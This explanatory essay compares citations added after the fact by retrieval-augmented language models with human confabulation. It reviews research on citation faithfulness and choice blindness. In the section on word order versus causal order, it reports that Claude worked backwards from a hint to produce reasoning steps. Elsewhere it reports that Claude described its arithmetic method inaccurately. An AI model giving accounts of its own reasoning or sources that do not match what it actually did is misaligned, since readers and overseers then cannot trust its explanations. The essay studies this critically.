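# Post Hoc Citations in Language Models and Human Confabulation

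## What does it mean to say a citation was added after the answer?

A post hoc citation is one that a writer or machine selects after the answer is settled, so it cannot have caused the answer. The idea matters now because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, attach numbered references and links to much of what they write. Readers tend to take these as a record of where an answer came from. Sometimes they are right, but at other times the model would have written the same sentence without any document, and the reference leads to a text that happens to agree with it.

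People do something similar, which psychologists call confabulation. When asked why they chose or believed something, they often sincerely give a reason that did not influence the choice or belief. In both cases, the account of where an answer came from can be wrong even though the answer is right.

### How a model writes an answer and a citation

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model processes all the text so far and computes a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

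The facts in a model's answer can come from its parametric memory or its context. Parametric memory is what the model can state from training alone, and it is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The context is the text that a user or a system gives the model to read before and while it answers. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined the two in a design they named retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Their version paired a trained text generator with a searchable index of Wikipedia.

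The basic procedure, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it, has changed little since then. Before any question arrives, software cuts a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. When a question comes in, a retriever searches the index for passages that match it and places them in the model's context alongside the question. The model then writes its answer. In newer systems, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and how often. The weights stay frozen throughout, and nothing in the procedure stops the model from drawing on its parametric memory.

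A model's memory and the text in its context can therefore compete as sources for an answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested this in *Memory vs. Context?* by telling 31 models that the capital of Poland is London, then asking for the capital. They counted "London" as an answer from the context and "Warsaw" as an answer from memory. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, with a good deal of variation between model families. Every model relied more on the context when a fluent passage elaborated the false claim. The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. In one model, rephrasing alone changed the rate of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the exact figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems. Still, the results make it hard to say that any model simply "uses its documents" or "uses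 its memory".

The test works only because the document and the model's weights favour different answers. When both favour "Warsaw", the model writes "Warsaw" whichever one it relies on, so we can't tell from the answer which it used.

The model generates citation markers as text, so they don't automatically record what it read. In the setup described in OpenAI's guide to citation formatting, developers give each passage an identifier, the model writes that identifier between special characters, and ordinary software turns the result into a link. The guide's sample instructions include a warning never to invent identifiers, which would be unnecessary if markers were a log of what the model had read. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation for the Claude models describes a similar arrangement, in which software converts the model's output into a quoted passage and its position in the document.

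Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the point where a citation marker begins. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered a question, such as what the capital of Uganda is, the next token could be an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. They measured the model's inclination to cite as the difference between the two tokens' scores. On this view, a citation is one more prediction about what text comes next. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the marker "a promise about provenance", but the process that writes the marker does not enforce that promise.

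### Existence, support and dependence

A reader can ask whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model's answer depended on it. These questions can have different answers and take different amounts of work to settle.

Whether the cited work exists is usually the easiest thing to check. A model with no retrieval can write an ungrounded citation, meaning one that comes from parametric memory, and its title and authors may not match any real publication. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, note that these fabricated references are relatively easy to spot. Searching a library catalogue will normally expose one.

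Checking support takes more effort, since somebody has to read the source and compare it with the sentence. Researchers often use a second model to judge whether the passage implies the claim. If it does, Wallat and colleagues call this citation correctness. A correct citation doesn't guarantee a true answer, because the sentence may repeat a mistake in the source.

Neither check touches dependence. A source can exist and support the claim and still have contributed nothing to it. Citation faithfulness is the name that Wallat and colleagues give to the stronger property, and they define it formally. Let *s* be a statement the model generates, let *A* be the set of documents retrieved as its context, and let *a* be one document. The pair (*s*, *a*) is a faithful citation if

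- *a* belongs to *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* has a causal impact on *s*.

Requiring the cited document to belong to *A* rules out every ungrounded citation, even an accurate one, because no document was present to influence the answer. A faithful citation must also be correct, so it fails if the document shaped the sentence but does not support the claim. Earlier research used "faithfulness" for support alone, so a system that scored high under that usage may never have been tested for whether the cited documents influenced its answers.

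Causal impact is the difficult condition. Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract, but they derive two testable consequences from it. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same one another way, such as from a second document or its own memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does. Their planting probe copies words from an answer into a document the model did not cite, then checks whether the citation changes.

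The allowance for "another route" limits what a simple deletion test can prove. Suppose a model takes a fact from a document, and an experimenter then removes the document. If the same fact is also in the model's weights, the model may well write it again. The unchanged answer shows that the model could answer without the document, but not that it didn't use the document the first time.

### The capital of Germany

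Wallat and colleagues illustrate the definition with the question "What is the capital of Germany?", which almost any model can answer from memory. The context holds two documents. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 contains a remark about Berlin's nightlife. The model answers that the capital is Berlin and cites both documents.

The model may have drawn "Berlin" from document 1, in which case its citation of that document is correct and faithful. Or it may have drawn "Berlin" from parametric memory, then cited document 1 because it matched that answer. The citation would still be correct, since the document supports the sentence, but unfaithful, because the answer didn't come from the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and describe the citation as right for the wrong reason.

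The citation of document 2 is a more obvious error, because anyone who opens the document will see that its remark about night-life doesn't establish which city is the capital. Here too the answer came from memory, and the model cited document 2 only because the word "Berlin" appears in it.

The two readings of document 1 produce exactly the same text, so nobody can tell them apart from a single answer. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that no one can observe faithfulness from a model's input and output alone, and that researchers have to look inside the model. That may be too strong, since changing the input and seeing how the output changes also gives evidence about causes, though it is less direct.

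The distinction matters little in the Berlin example, but it matters more in Van Dort and Heuss's example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from its training data and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. The citation is correct for now. If the hospital later replaces the document with a revised one, a reader who believes the answer came from the document will expect the answer to change too, but the system may still give the answer it learned in training.

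### Order on the page and order of cause

"Added after the answer" sounds like a statement about time, and it mixes up the order of words on the page with the order of cause and effect. These two orders can differ.

Most citation markers come after the sentence they belong to. This is a layout convention, and OpenAI's guide requires markers to follow the punctuation. In a RAG system, the documents are in the context before the model starts writing, so a document can shape a sentence before the model adds the marker, much as a historian writes a paragraph from an archive and then adds the footnote.

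Telling a model to cite its sources can change the text it writes before the citation marker. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Before You Speak*, tested Amazon's shopping assistant with a prompt that left citations out and with one that told the model to cite its sources. On real customer queries, the share of claims supported by the retrieved evidence was 83.86% with the first prompt and 95.46% with the second. On 60 other queries, chosen because the retriever had found nothing relevant, the model with the citation prompt always indicated that the information was missing. Yet only about 71% of the citations on the real queries pointed to evidence that supported the sentence. An instruction to cite can therefore improve an answer even when the answer doesn't depend on the particular source it names.

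A model that writes one token at a time can still settle on a later word early. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The concept "rabbit" was already active inside the model before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, the line ended in "green". The planned last word had been shaping the words before it. The study didn't look at citations, but a citation marker at the end of a sentence could in principle shape the words before it in the same way.

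A citation can also come first on the page without having shaped the answer. An answer that opens with "According to the guideline" appears to follow from the guideline, but the model might have reached the same conclusion without it. Anthropic's researchers saw something similar when they gave Claude a hard calculation and a hint about the result. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint and produced intermediate steps that would lead to it, and these steps appeared before the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that the final answer can be decoded from a model's internal activity before the reasoning starts, although *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that this does not establish when the model committed to the answer.

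Retrieval can also follow a draft answer. Tang and colleagues describe a method called HyDE, in which a model first writes a hypothetical answer and the system then searches for documents that resemble it. The retrieved document enters the context before the final answer, but the system chose it because it resembles the model's draft. The eventual citation can still be faithful, since the document may correct the draft, but the fact that the document came before the final answer is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems.

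Models may also produce citations in parallel with answers, so that the citation comes neither before nor after the answer in any useful sense. Van Dort and Heuss suggest this based on activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see which parts change the output. The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences on whether a citation followed. A match between a name in the document and the same name in the question had more influence. The suggestion is tentative because they tested one fairly small model with a single document per question and did not trace how the model arrived at its answers. If it is right, some citations are post hoc only in their position in the text, and the problem with them is that the process that produces the citation has little to do with the one that produces the answer.

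### Confabulation

Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes confabulation as telling a story that the relevant evidence does not support, while sincerely believing it. A person who knows the story is unfounded is lying instead. Clinical confabulation mainly involves false memories. Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage, said he had been married for four months when he had been married for 30 years, and explained his four children by saying they were adopted. Everyday confabulation concerns the reasons people give for their choices. Bortolotti imagines a company director who says she hired Tim over Arya because he had more experience, although Arya had just as much. The director's memory is sound, but she has no access to what influenced her choice and gives an ungrounded explanation instead.

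Older definitions required a confabulation to be false. Bortolotti prefers to ask whether the claim rests on evidence, because an ungrounded claim can be true by accident, and *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* also argues against building falsity into the term. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, goes further for memory and defines confabulation by the lack of a proper causal connection to the past. In one of his examples, a hypochondriac seems to remember, on little or no evidence, having had thyroid cancer, and did have it, though no doctor ever detected it. Bernecker calls this veridical confabulation because the "memory" is accurate but lacks that connection.

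The hypochondriac's case closely resembles the correct but unused citation of document 1, except that the hypochondriac's belief is itself unfounded. A model that writes "Berlin" from parametric memory may have learned the fact from thousands of reliable texts, so that only its account of where the answer came from is wrong. In that respect the model is more like the company director than the patient.

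Research on people is relevant to citations partly because psychologists had to solve the same problem. A sincere and sensible reason doesn't prove what caused someone's behavior, so they set up situations in which they controlled the cause and compared it with the reason people gave. The research is also more directly relevant because models learn to explain themselves from text that people wrote. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found one internal path that approximated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the result, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned this explanation from people but worked out how to do the arithmetic by itself.

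These similarities don't make a model's post-rationalization the same thing as human confabulation. The phrase "without intent to deceive" is clear when applied to Henry but much less so for a language model, and different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. Experiments on models also have an advantage, because psychologists can't have a person make the same choice again with no memory of the first time. Van Dort and Heuss ran every question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

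## Can people report why they chose as they did?

Psychologists can vary a situation across many people, see which factors change their choices, and ask each person for their reasons. If a factor clearly changes people's choices and nobody mentions it, the reasons they give are at best incomplete. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected experiments of this kind in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. Psychologists and philosophers still argue about that conclusion.

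People answer "why" questions easily, though, and Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they do so by applying a theory about what usually causes what. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests has probably asked themselves why people enjoy parties and found a plausible answer, rather than observed that liking the guests caused their enjoyment. They may also have checked that nobody they strongly disliked was there. When people have no such theory, they can say little about the cause. For example, people asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name usually say that it just came to them.

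An explanation reached this way can still be right if the plausible cause is also the real one. But an outsider with the same theory would give the same explanation, so a correct explanation doesn't prove that the person observed the cause, much as a correct citation doesn't prove that a model used the document.

### Stockings, detergent and a novel

In the best-known of these experiments, researchers ran what looked like a consumer survey in a shop. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality and why. All four pairs were identical. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but no one gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried look.

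Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence shoppers through the smell of the garments. They saw a similar preference for items on the right when 378 people judged four different nightgowns. They weren't sure why position mattered. Perhaps shoppers look from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen the later items.

Because the stockings were identical, anyone who pointed to a better knit or weave was wrong about the stockings. People's denials that position affected their choice are weaker evidence because, as Nisbett and Wilson conceded, people might have been aware of the effect and denied it to avoid looking foolish.

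They ran another experiment in which participants had less reason to be embarrassed. They had 81 male psychology students memorize word pairs, some chosen to bring a particular word to mind later. For example, they expected "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent in a later word-association task. All eight cues they tested made the target words more common, on average doubling their frequency from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

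Some of these reasons may have been true. If a cue raises the rate from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway, and nobody can tell which half. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that the factor they manipulated was often only one of several causes, and that people may have been right to call something else more important. Their better evidence came from a follow-up question about the word pairs, when about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably influenced them. For each target word, the researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number they estimated had been influenced. The result ranged from 0%, where nobody reported an influence that had occurred, to 244%, where more than twice as many students reported an influence as the researchers estimated had been influenced.

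People also credit things that made no difference. In a third experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who read it said the description had increased the impact. This is the closest of these mistakes to an unfaithful citation, because the readers named a passage that was in front of them and fitted their response but hadn't contributed to it.

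### What an outsider would have guessed

If people explain themselves with shared theories, outsiders should be able to produce the same explanations without having been there. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. They varied five details independently: whether the file mentioned that she was attractive, that she had excellent grades, that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and that she had been in a serious car accident, and whether readers were told they would meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how much each detail had affected each rating. A separate group, who never saw the file, said how such details would affect their opinion of someone.

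The readers' reports were almost exactly right for intelligence, correlating at 0.94 with the true effects of the five details, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The observers did slightly better, at 0.98. The readers' reports were inaccurate for the other three ratings, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers were about as inaccurate. Readers and observers agreed closely with each other on all four ratings, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were working from the same theories. Our culture has a much clearer theory of what makes a person seem intelligent than of what makes them likeable.

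They also concluded from the result that a correct explanation counts as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

This experiment has two limitations. With five details, each correlation rests on only five average effects. More importantly, the researchers measured those effects by comparing groups, so they could not tell how much the spilled coffee had affected any one reader. If some readers held it against the applicant and others liked her more for it, the averages would not show that each reader knew which they had done, even if they all did.

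Critics can also object that the studies were chosen to show failure. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they picked situations largely because they expected people to be wrong. They added that they were bad at picking them, since most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and several they expected to be irrelevant had one. That makes it less likely that they rigged the results, but it doesn't make their situations a fair sample of everyday decisions. The experiments show that people can be sincerely and fluently wrong about why they did something, but not how often this happens.

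### Patients with a divided brain

With some neurological patients, researchers can supply the cause of a single action themselves. Surgeons had treated these patients' severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The left hemisphere controls the right hand and receives what the eyes see to the right of centre, and the right hemisphere does the same for the left side. In most people, the left hemisphere also produces speech. An experimenter can show a picture mainly to one hemisphere by flashing it to one side for a fraction of a second.

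Michael Gazzaniga, who pioneered this research, partly with Joseph LeDoux, showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* recounts that the patient then had to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. The speaking hemisphere hadn't seen the snow, so the honest answer to why he had picked the shovel was that he didn't know. Instead, according to Gazzaniga's account on The Planetary Society's website, he said that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". Macmillan's textbook chapter *Our Divided Brain* describes a similar case. When experimenters flashed the word "Walk" to a patient's right hemisphere, the patient got up and walked, then said he was going to get a Coke. Gazzaniga came to call the left hemisphere an "interpreter"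 that constantly constructs explanations for what the person does.

A chicken shed is a perfectly good reason to choose a shovel. It just wasn't what moved the patient's left hand.

It is less clear how far findings from these patients apply to other people, because there are few such patients and surgeons did not cut the same fibres in all of them. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) described a boy known as P.S. whose right hemisphere couldn't speak but could spell answers in Scrabble letters. When they asked what job he would pick, flashing the word "job" only to his right hemisphere, his left hand spelled "automobile race". Aloud, he said he wanted to be a draftsman. No other split-brain patient had shown so much language in the right hemisphere, and the seizures P.S. had on the left side of his brain from about the age of two may explain the difference. LeDoux and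 his colleagues warned that his case showed what can exist in a brain, not what normally does.

More recent work also suggests that the two hemispheres are not completely cut off from each other. In *Split-Brain*, a joint review by twelve researchers who don't all agree with one another, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out that these patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in their field of view, even when they can't say what it was. A patient who claimed to have seen nothing may have meant that he couldn't name it. One patient's accuracy depended on where a picture appeared and hardly at all on whether he answered with his left hand, his right hand or his voice. Some information evidently passes between the hemispheres, perhaps through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact, or through small movements of the eyes and face that one hemisphere makes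 and the other detects. These findings don't make the chicken shed a better explanation of why the patient chose the shovel, but they do make the cases a poor guide to how often people with intact brains invent their reasons.

### Reasons and the causes of having them

In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2015) argues that psychologists have misread the stocking study. He holds that the reason a person acts on is a consideration, something they take to be a fact about the world, and that this is separate from what caused them to believe it or give it weight. A pair of stockings might seem smoother because it is on the right of the table. A shopper who then picks it for its smoothness is right about their reason, even though the pair is no smoother than the others. Its position explains why the shopper had that reason, but almost nobody chooses stockings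 on the grounds that they are on the right.

Sandis applies the same distinction to hiring. Frank hires Arno instead of Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. The belief is false and comes from an unconscious gender bias, but it is still the reason Frank acts on. The company director in Bortolotti's example, who cited Tim's greater experience, might be in the same position. If she believed at the time that Tim had more experience, she made a biased mistake about the candidates but reported her reason accurately.

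Sandis is right about the shoppers if they came to think that one pair was better before they chose it, but nobody recorded their impressions beforehand. If they formed that impression only when the interviewer asked for a reason, it was post hoc. To show that impressions can come first, Sandis cites a marketing test from the 1950s in which women spent several weeks trying what they believed were three different detergents, although only the boxes differed. The women reported that the detergent from the yellow box was too strong and that the one from the blue box left clothes dirty. The packaging had probably changed what they believed before they gave a verdict. Sandis accepts that people sometimes invent a reason when they had none, for example under hypnosis or when an experimenter has secretly swapped the option they chose.

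The shoppers' denial is harder to defend. They said that position had no effect, but if it made the stockings seem smoother, they were wrong. Sandis reasonably wants to know exactly what the interviewers asked, but his distinction supports only the reasons people gave, not their claims about what had influenced them. A company that wants to remove bias from its hiring needs to know about those influences, and Frank can't report them.

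*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, makes a related objection. It argues that sceptics test whether people know the causes of a decision process, then wrongly draw conclusions about whether people can observe the process itself. On this view, a shopper might accurately describe comparing the fabrics, hesitating and settling on one pair, without knowing what had influenced the comparison. The article also objects that sceptics mistake reasoning and looking back for introspection. Nisbett and Wilson had partly allowed for this, writing that their studies couldn't prove that people are never accurate, and that a proper test might involve interrupting people in the middle of a decision or training them to observe it.

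### Choosing homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough recent evidence that people do know how they choose. The researchers worked out how each person had made their decisions and compared this with the person's own explanation, rather than comparing group averages. The five studies had 1,144 participants after exclusions, from samples that matched the US population for age, race and gender.

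In the first three studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options. In two of the studies the options were imaginary homes to rent. In the third they were real films, and the participant would have to watch the trailer for one of them. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to explain it afterwards.

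To recover how someone had chosen, the researchers fitted mathematical models to their choices. In the standard model, a person gives each attribute a weight *w*, which can be negative, and adds up an option's scores *x* on the nine attributes to get its overall value:

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

The larger the gap in value between options A and B, the more likely the person is to pick the better one:

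P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*V*_A − *V*_B)))

Here β describes how consistently the person follows the values. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that best account for the choices.

Many people use shortcuts, though, so the researchers also fitted versions with three simplifications. A person might consider only one attribute, weight every attribute they care about equally, or note only which option is better on each attribute and not by how much. These can be combined, which gives six possible methods including the standard one. The fitting procedure penalizes the more flexible models, which would otherwise have an automatic advantage. Only 40% of participants used the standard method. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they probably misjudged people's self-knowledge. To test the procedure, the researchers ran it on simulated decision-makers whose methods they knew.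 It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. For each shortcut, they read a plain description and said how well it matched what they had done. To score the weights, the researchers correlated each person's nine reported weights with their nine fitted ones. They counted a reported method as correct only if the person was right about all three shortcuts, which would happen about one time in six by guessing.

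| Study | Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | The same, without people who used a single attribute | Reported the method fully correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, new choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

The third column matters because about half of the people choosing homes had relied on one attribute, and it is easy to remember looking only at the price, for example. Leaving those people out lowers the scores a little. People were clearly better at reporting which attributes they had cared about than how they had combined them.

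The last two studies applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. Morris and colleagues paired new participants with earlier ones, showed them every choice their partner had made, and paid them according to how accurately they described the partner's weights and method. These observers knew far more than the ones in the crisis-centre experiment, who had never seen the file. They still did worse than the people who had made the choices, who received no bonus for accuracy, so the deciders must have been using something the observers didn't have. The deciders' correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and they were somewhat more likely to identify the correct method.

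People who accurately report why they made a choice may not be using introspection. They might instead rely on private theories about themselves, such as that they hate small homes, or on memories of similar decisions. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because experience of renting homes or choosing films didn't make people more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they were observing in age, race and so on. Nisbett and Wilson had also accepted that people know their own intentions and what they paid attention to. Someone who decides at the start to go by price alone could report that correctly without observing any hidden process. But a listener who only wants a true account of the decision has little reason to care how the speaker arrived at it.

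Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists, who underestimated how well people would report their weights. On average they predicted a correlation of 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher. Their average prediction for the method was 36%, which was almost exactly right.

### When a person's explanation is accurate

These results don't overturn the stocking study, because Morris and colleagues didn't ask about influences like position. They shuffled the order of the homes and excluded anyone who picked the same side more than 80% of the time. Every influence they asked about was a sensible reason for choosing, printed in a table that people had to look at for at least seven seconds per choice. They acknowledge that people may be less aware of attributes that aren't spelled out for them, and that low-stakes choices repeated 100 times may encourage simple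 methods that are easy to report. They also suggest combining the two lines of research by using a subtle visual cue to shift how people weigh the attributes, then testing whether people can report the shift.

The evidence so far supports trusting people about the considerations they deliberately weighed, especially when they weighed only a few and decided recently. This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson predicted. They expected accurate reports when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes, as when you explain that you dislike a stranger because he hit you. But they also expected outsiders to identify the causes just as accurately, which was wrong, at least for choices like these.

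People are much less reliable at reporting influences that don't look like reasons, such as position, order, or the presence of other people. Bibb Latané and John Darley found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are other witnesses. They asked participants about this in every way they could think of, but the participants persistently denied that the other people had affected them. Reports also become less reliable over time, because people forget what was in front of them and fall back on what would usually explain such a choice.

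Confidence is a poor guide to whether an explanation is accurate. Accuracy in the home and film studies ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful about their own minds were no more accurate than anyone else.

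## Do people notice when they defend a choice they did not make?

The studies of stockings and word pairs showed that some people gave wrong reasons, but often couldn't show which people did. In 2005 a team based at Lund University in Sweden got round this problem with a card trick. They asked people to choose between two photographs of women, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. If someone then praised earrings that only the woman in the rejected photograph was wearing, the earrings couldn't have been the reason for the choice.

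Most people gave their reasons without objecting. The researchers called this choice blindness, which means failing to report that somebody has swapped your choice for the option you rejected, often while giving reasons for choosing that option. Recent experiments suggest that many people do notice the swap and keep quiet, despite what the name implies, so their reasons aren't necessarily confabulations.

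### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) recruited 120 people for what they described as a study of facial attractiveness. Each participant saw 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a card showing the opposite face behind each visible card. He laid the cards face down and slid a hidden one across the table, using his sleeve to cover the card the participant had seen. The participant picked up the new card and explained the choice. Participants also explained three choices where the experimenter hadn't swapped the cards.

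The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. Of the remaining 354 swaps, participants showed some sign of noticing 46 (13%) at the time.

Afterwards, an interviewer asked increasingly specific questions, then described the trick and asked whether people had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes looked through their pictures and picked out the ones they thought were wrong. The researchers added the swaps they correctly identified to the total, even if they had also picked out pictures that had not been swapped. The total was still no more than 26% of the swaps.

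Participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to look at each pair. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time, but even then, they noticed no more than 27% of swaps between the less similar faces as they happened. Overall, they were no better at noticing swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones. When asked about a hypothetical experiment with such a swap, 84% of the people who had noticed nothing said they would spot it.

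Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. They wanted to know what people do when they have no reason to check.

### Sorting the reasons

The researchers asked independent raters to compare both faces with the reasons people gave after a swap. They then placed the reasons on a rough scale from confabulated to truthful.

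Reasons at one end fitted only the swapped face. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said they chose her for her dark hair. Reasons at the other end fitted only the original face. One person, holding the swapped picture of a solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled, which may have been the real reason for their choice. The researchers placed a reason at either end only if all the raters agreed.

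The reasons between the two ends are harder to interpret because they can't be matched to one face. "She has a nice face" could apply to either woman, so the researchers put it in the middle. They put very detailed or emotional remarks, such as "I simply love this girl", closer to the confabulated end, and put "I don't know" and remarks in which people questioned their own motives closer to the truthful end. These placements are reasonable, but they are guesses.

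The researchers also compared the reasons people gave after swaps with those for their real choices. They expected people defending a choice they hadn't made to say less, sound less certain, laugh nervously or admit they had no idea. They found no difference on any of these measures, or in how detailed or emotional the reasons were. The only difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those reports.

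Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that if people explain choices they didn't make just as they explain the ones they did, their ordinary reasons may be confabulated too. Truthful reporting would then be "something that needs to be argued for".

The comparison shows that a listener can't rely on fluency or confidence to tell a true reason from a false one. It doesn't show that people also make up the reasons for their ordinary choices, because a true reason and a false one can be equally long, detailed and confident. The raters also couldn't apply their best test to ordinary choices, because the face in the person's hand was the one they had chosen. A reason that fitted that face might have been the real cause of the choice or something the person noticed afterwards.

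### Arguing for the opposite opinion

People may not care much which of two strangers is more attractive. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with 12 statements. Some people rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

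The original statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and uncovered a new set of statements, two of which were the opposite of those they had rated. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to. The researchers asked participants to read these statements aloud and explain their ratings.

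Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, nearly always at the time, and 69% accepted at least one. They caught more reversals when they held strong opinions, but they still missed about a third when they had given a statement the most extreme rating possible. Participants who considered their moral convictions strong were no more or less likely to notice a reversal than those who did not.

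To find out which side people had argued for, the researchers removed any mention of the rating from the transcripts and asked three raters who didn't know the original answers to judge how strongly each speaker agreed with the statement. When people had accepted a reversal, these judgements correlated at 0.71 with the reversed ratings. All three raters agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once.

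This was a much larger change than swapping one stranger's face for another, but it is weaker evidence of confabulation. Most people can think of a decent argument for either side of a debate about surveillance, so an argument for the reversed position isn't necessarily a false account of how someone reached the original one. Such an argument also need not rely on a detail found only in the swapped option, such as the earrings. The interviewers also repeated the reversed view back to participants by asking, for example, "so you do agree that" the government should do this. They did so to prevent misunderstandings, but it may also have made participants less willing to disagree.

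### Whether the swap changes what people prefer

People who believe they chose the swapped option may start to prefer it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) performed the card trick on 40 people and then had them choose from the same pairs again. When the experimenter hadn't swapped the faces, people chose the same face again 93.3% of the time. After a swap, they chose their original face again only 56.6% of the time.

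When people had missed the swap, they chose their original face again 43.8% of the time, so they more often chose the face they had first rejected. That figure may exaggerate the effect, since people are probably more likely to miss a swap when their initial preference is slight. The 56.6% figure avoids this problem because it covers every swap, noticed or not.

People might also have come to like the rejected face more simply because they had spent longer looking at it. In a second experiment, the researchers had one group look at the rejected face for ten seconds without pretending that they had chosen it. This group returned to their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for a group that had experienced swaps. With only 20 people in each group, the difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that believing they had chosen the face affected people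 more than looking at it did.

In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found another possible flaw in the Lund experiments, where people first rated the face they had supposedly chosen and then the other one. To save effort, people could have given the first face the higher score, and that score could have affected later ratings. Taya and colleagues ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who rated the faces individually after making all their choices. Participants reported 16.9% of the swaps at the time, a rate similar to that in the Lund experiments.

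The swaps still affected people's ratings about six minutes later. When people had explained a real choice, they rated the chosen face an average of 0.91 standard deviations above the rejected one. After a swap, they still rated their original choice higher, but by an average of only 0.38. The effect had disappeared about two weeks later, when 25 of them rated the faces again and the gaps were 0.58 for real choices and 0.55 for swapped ones.

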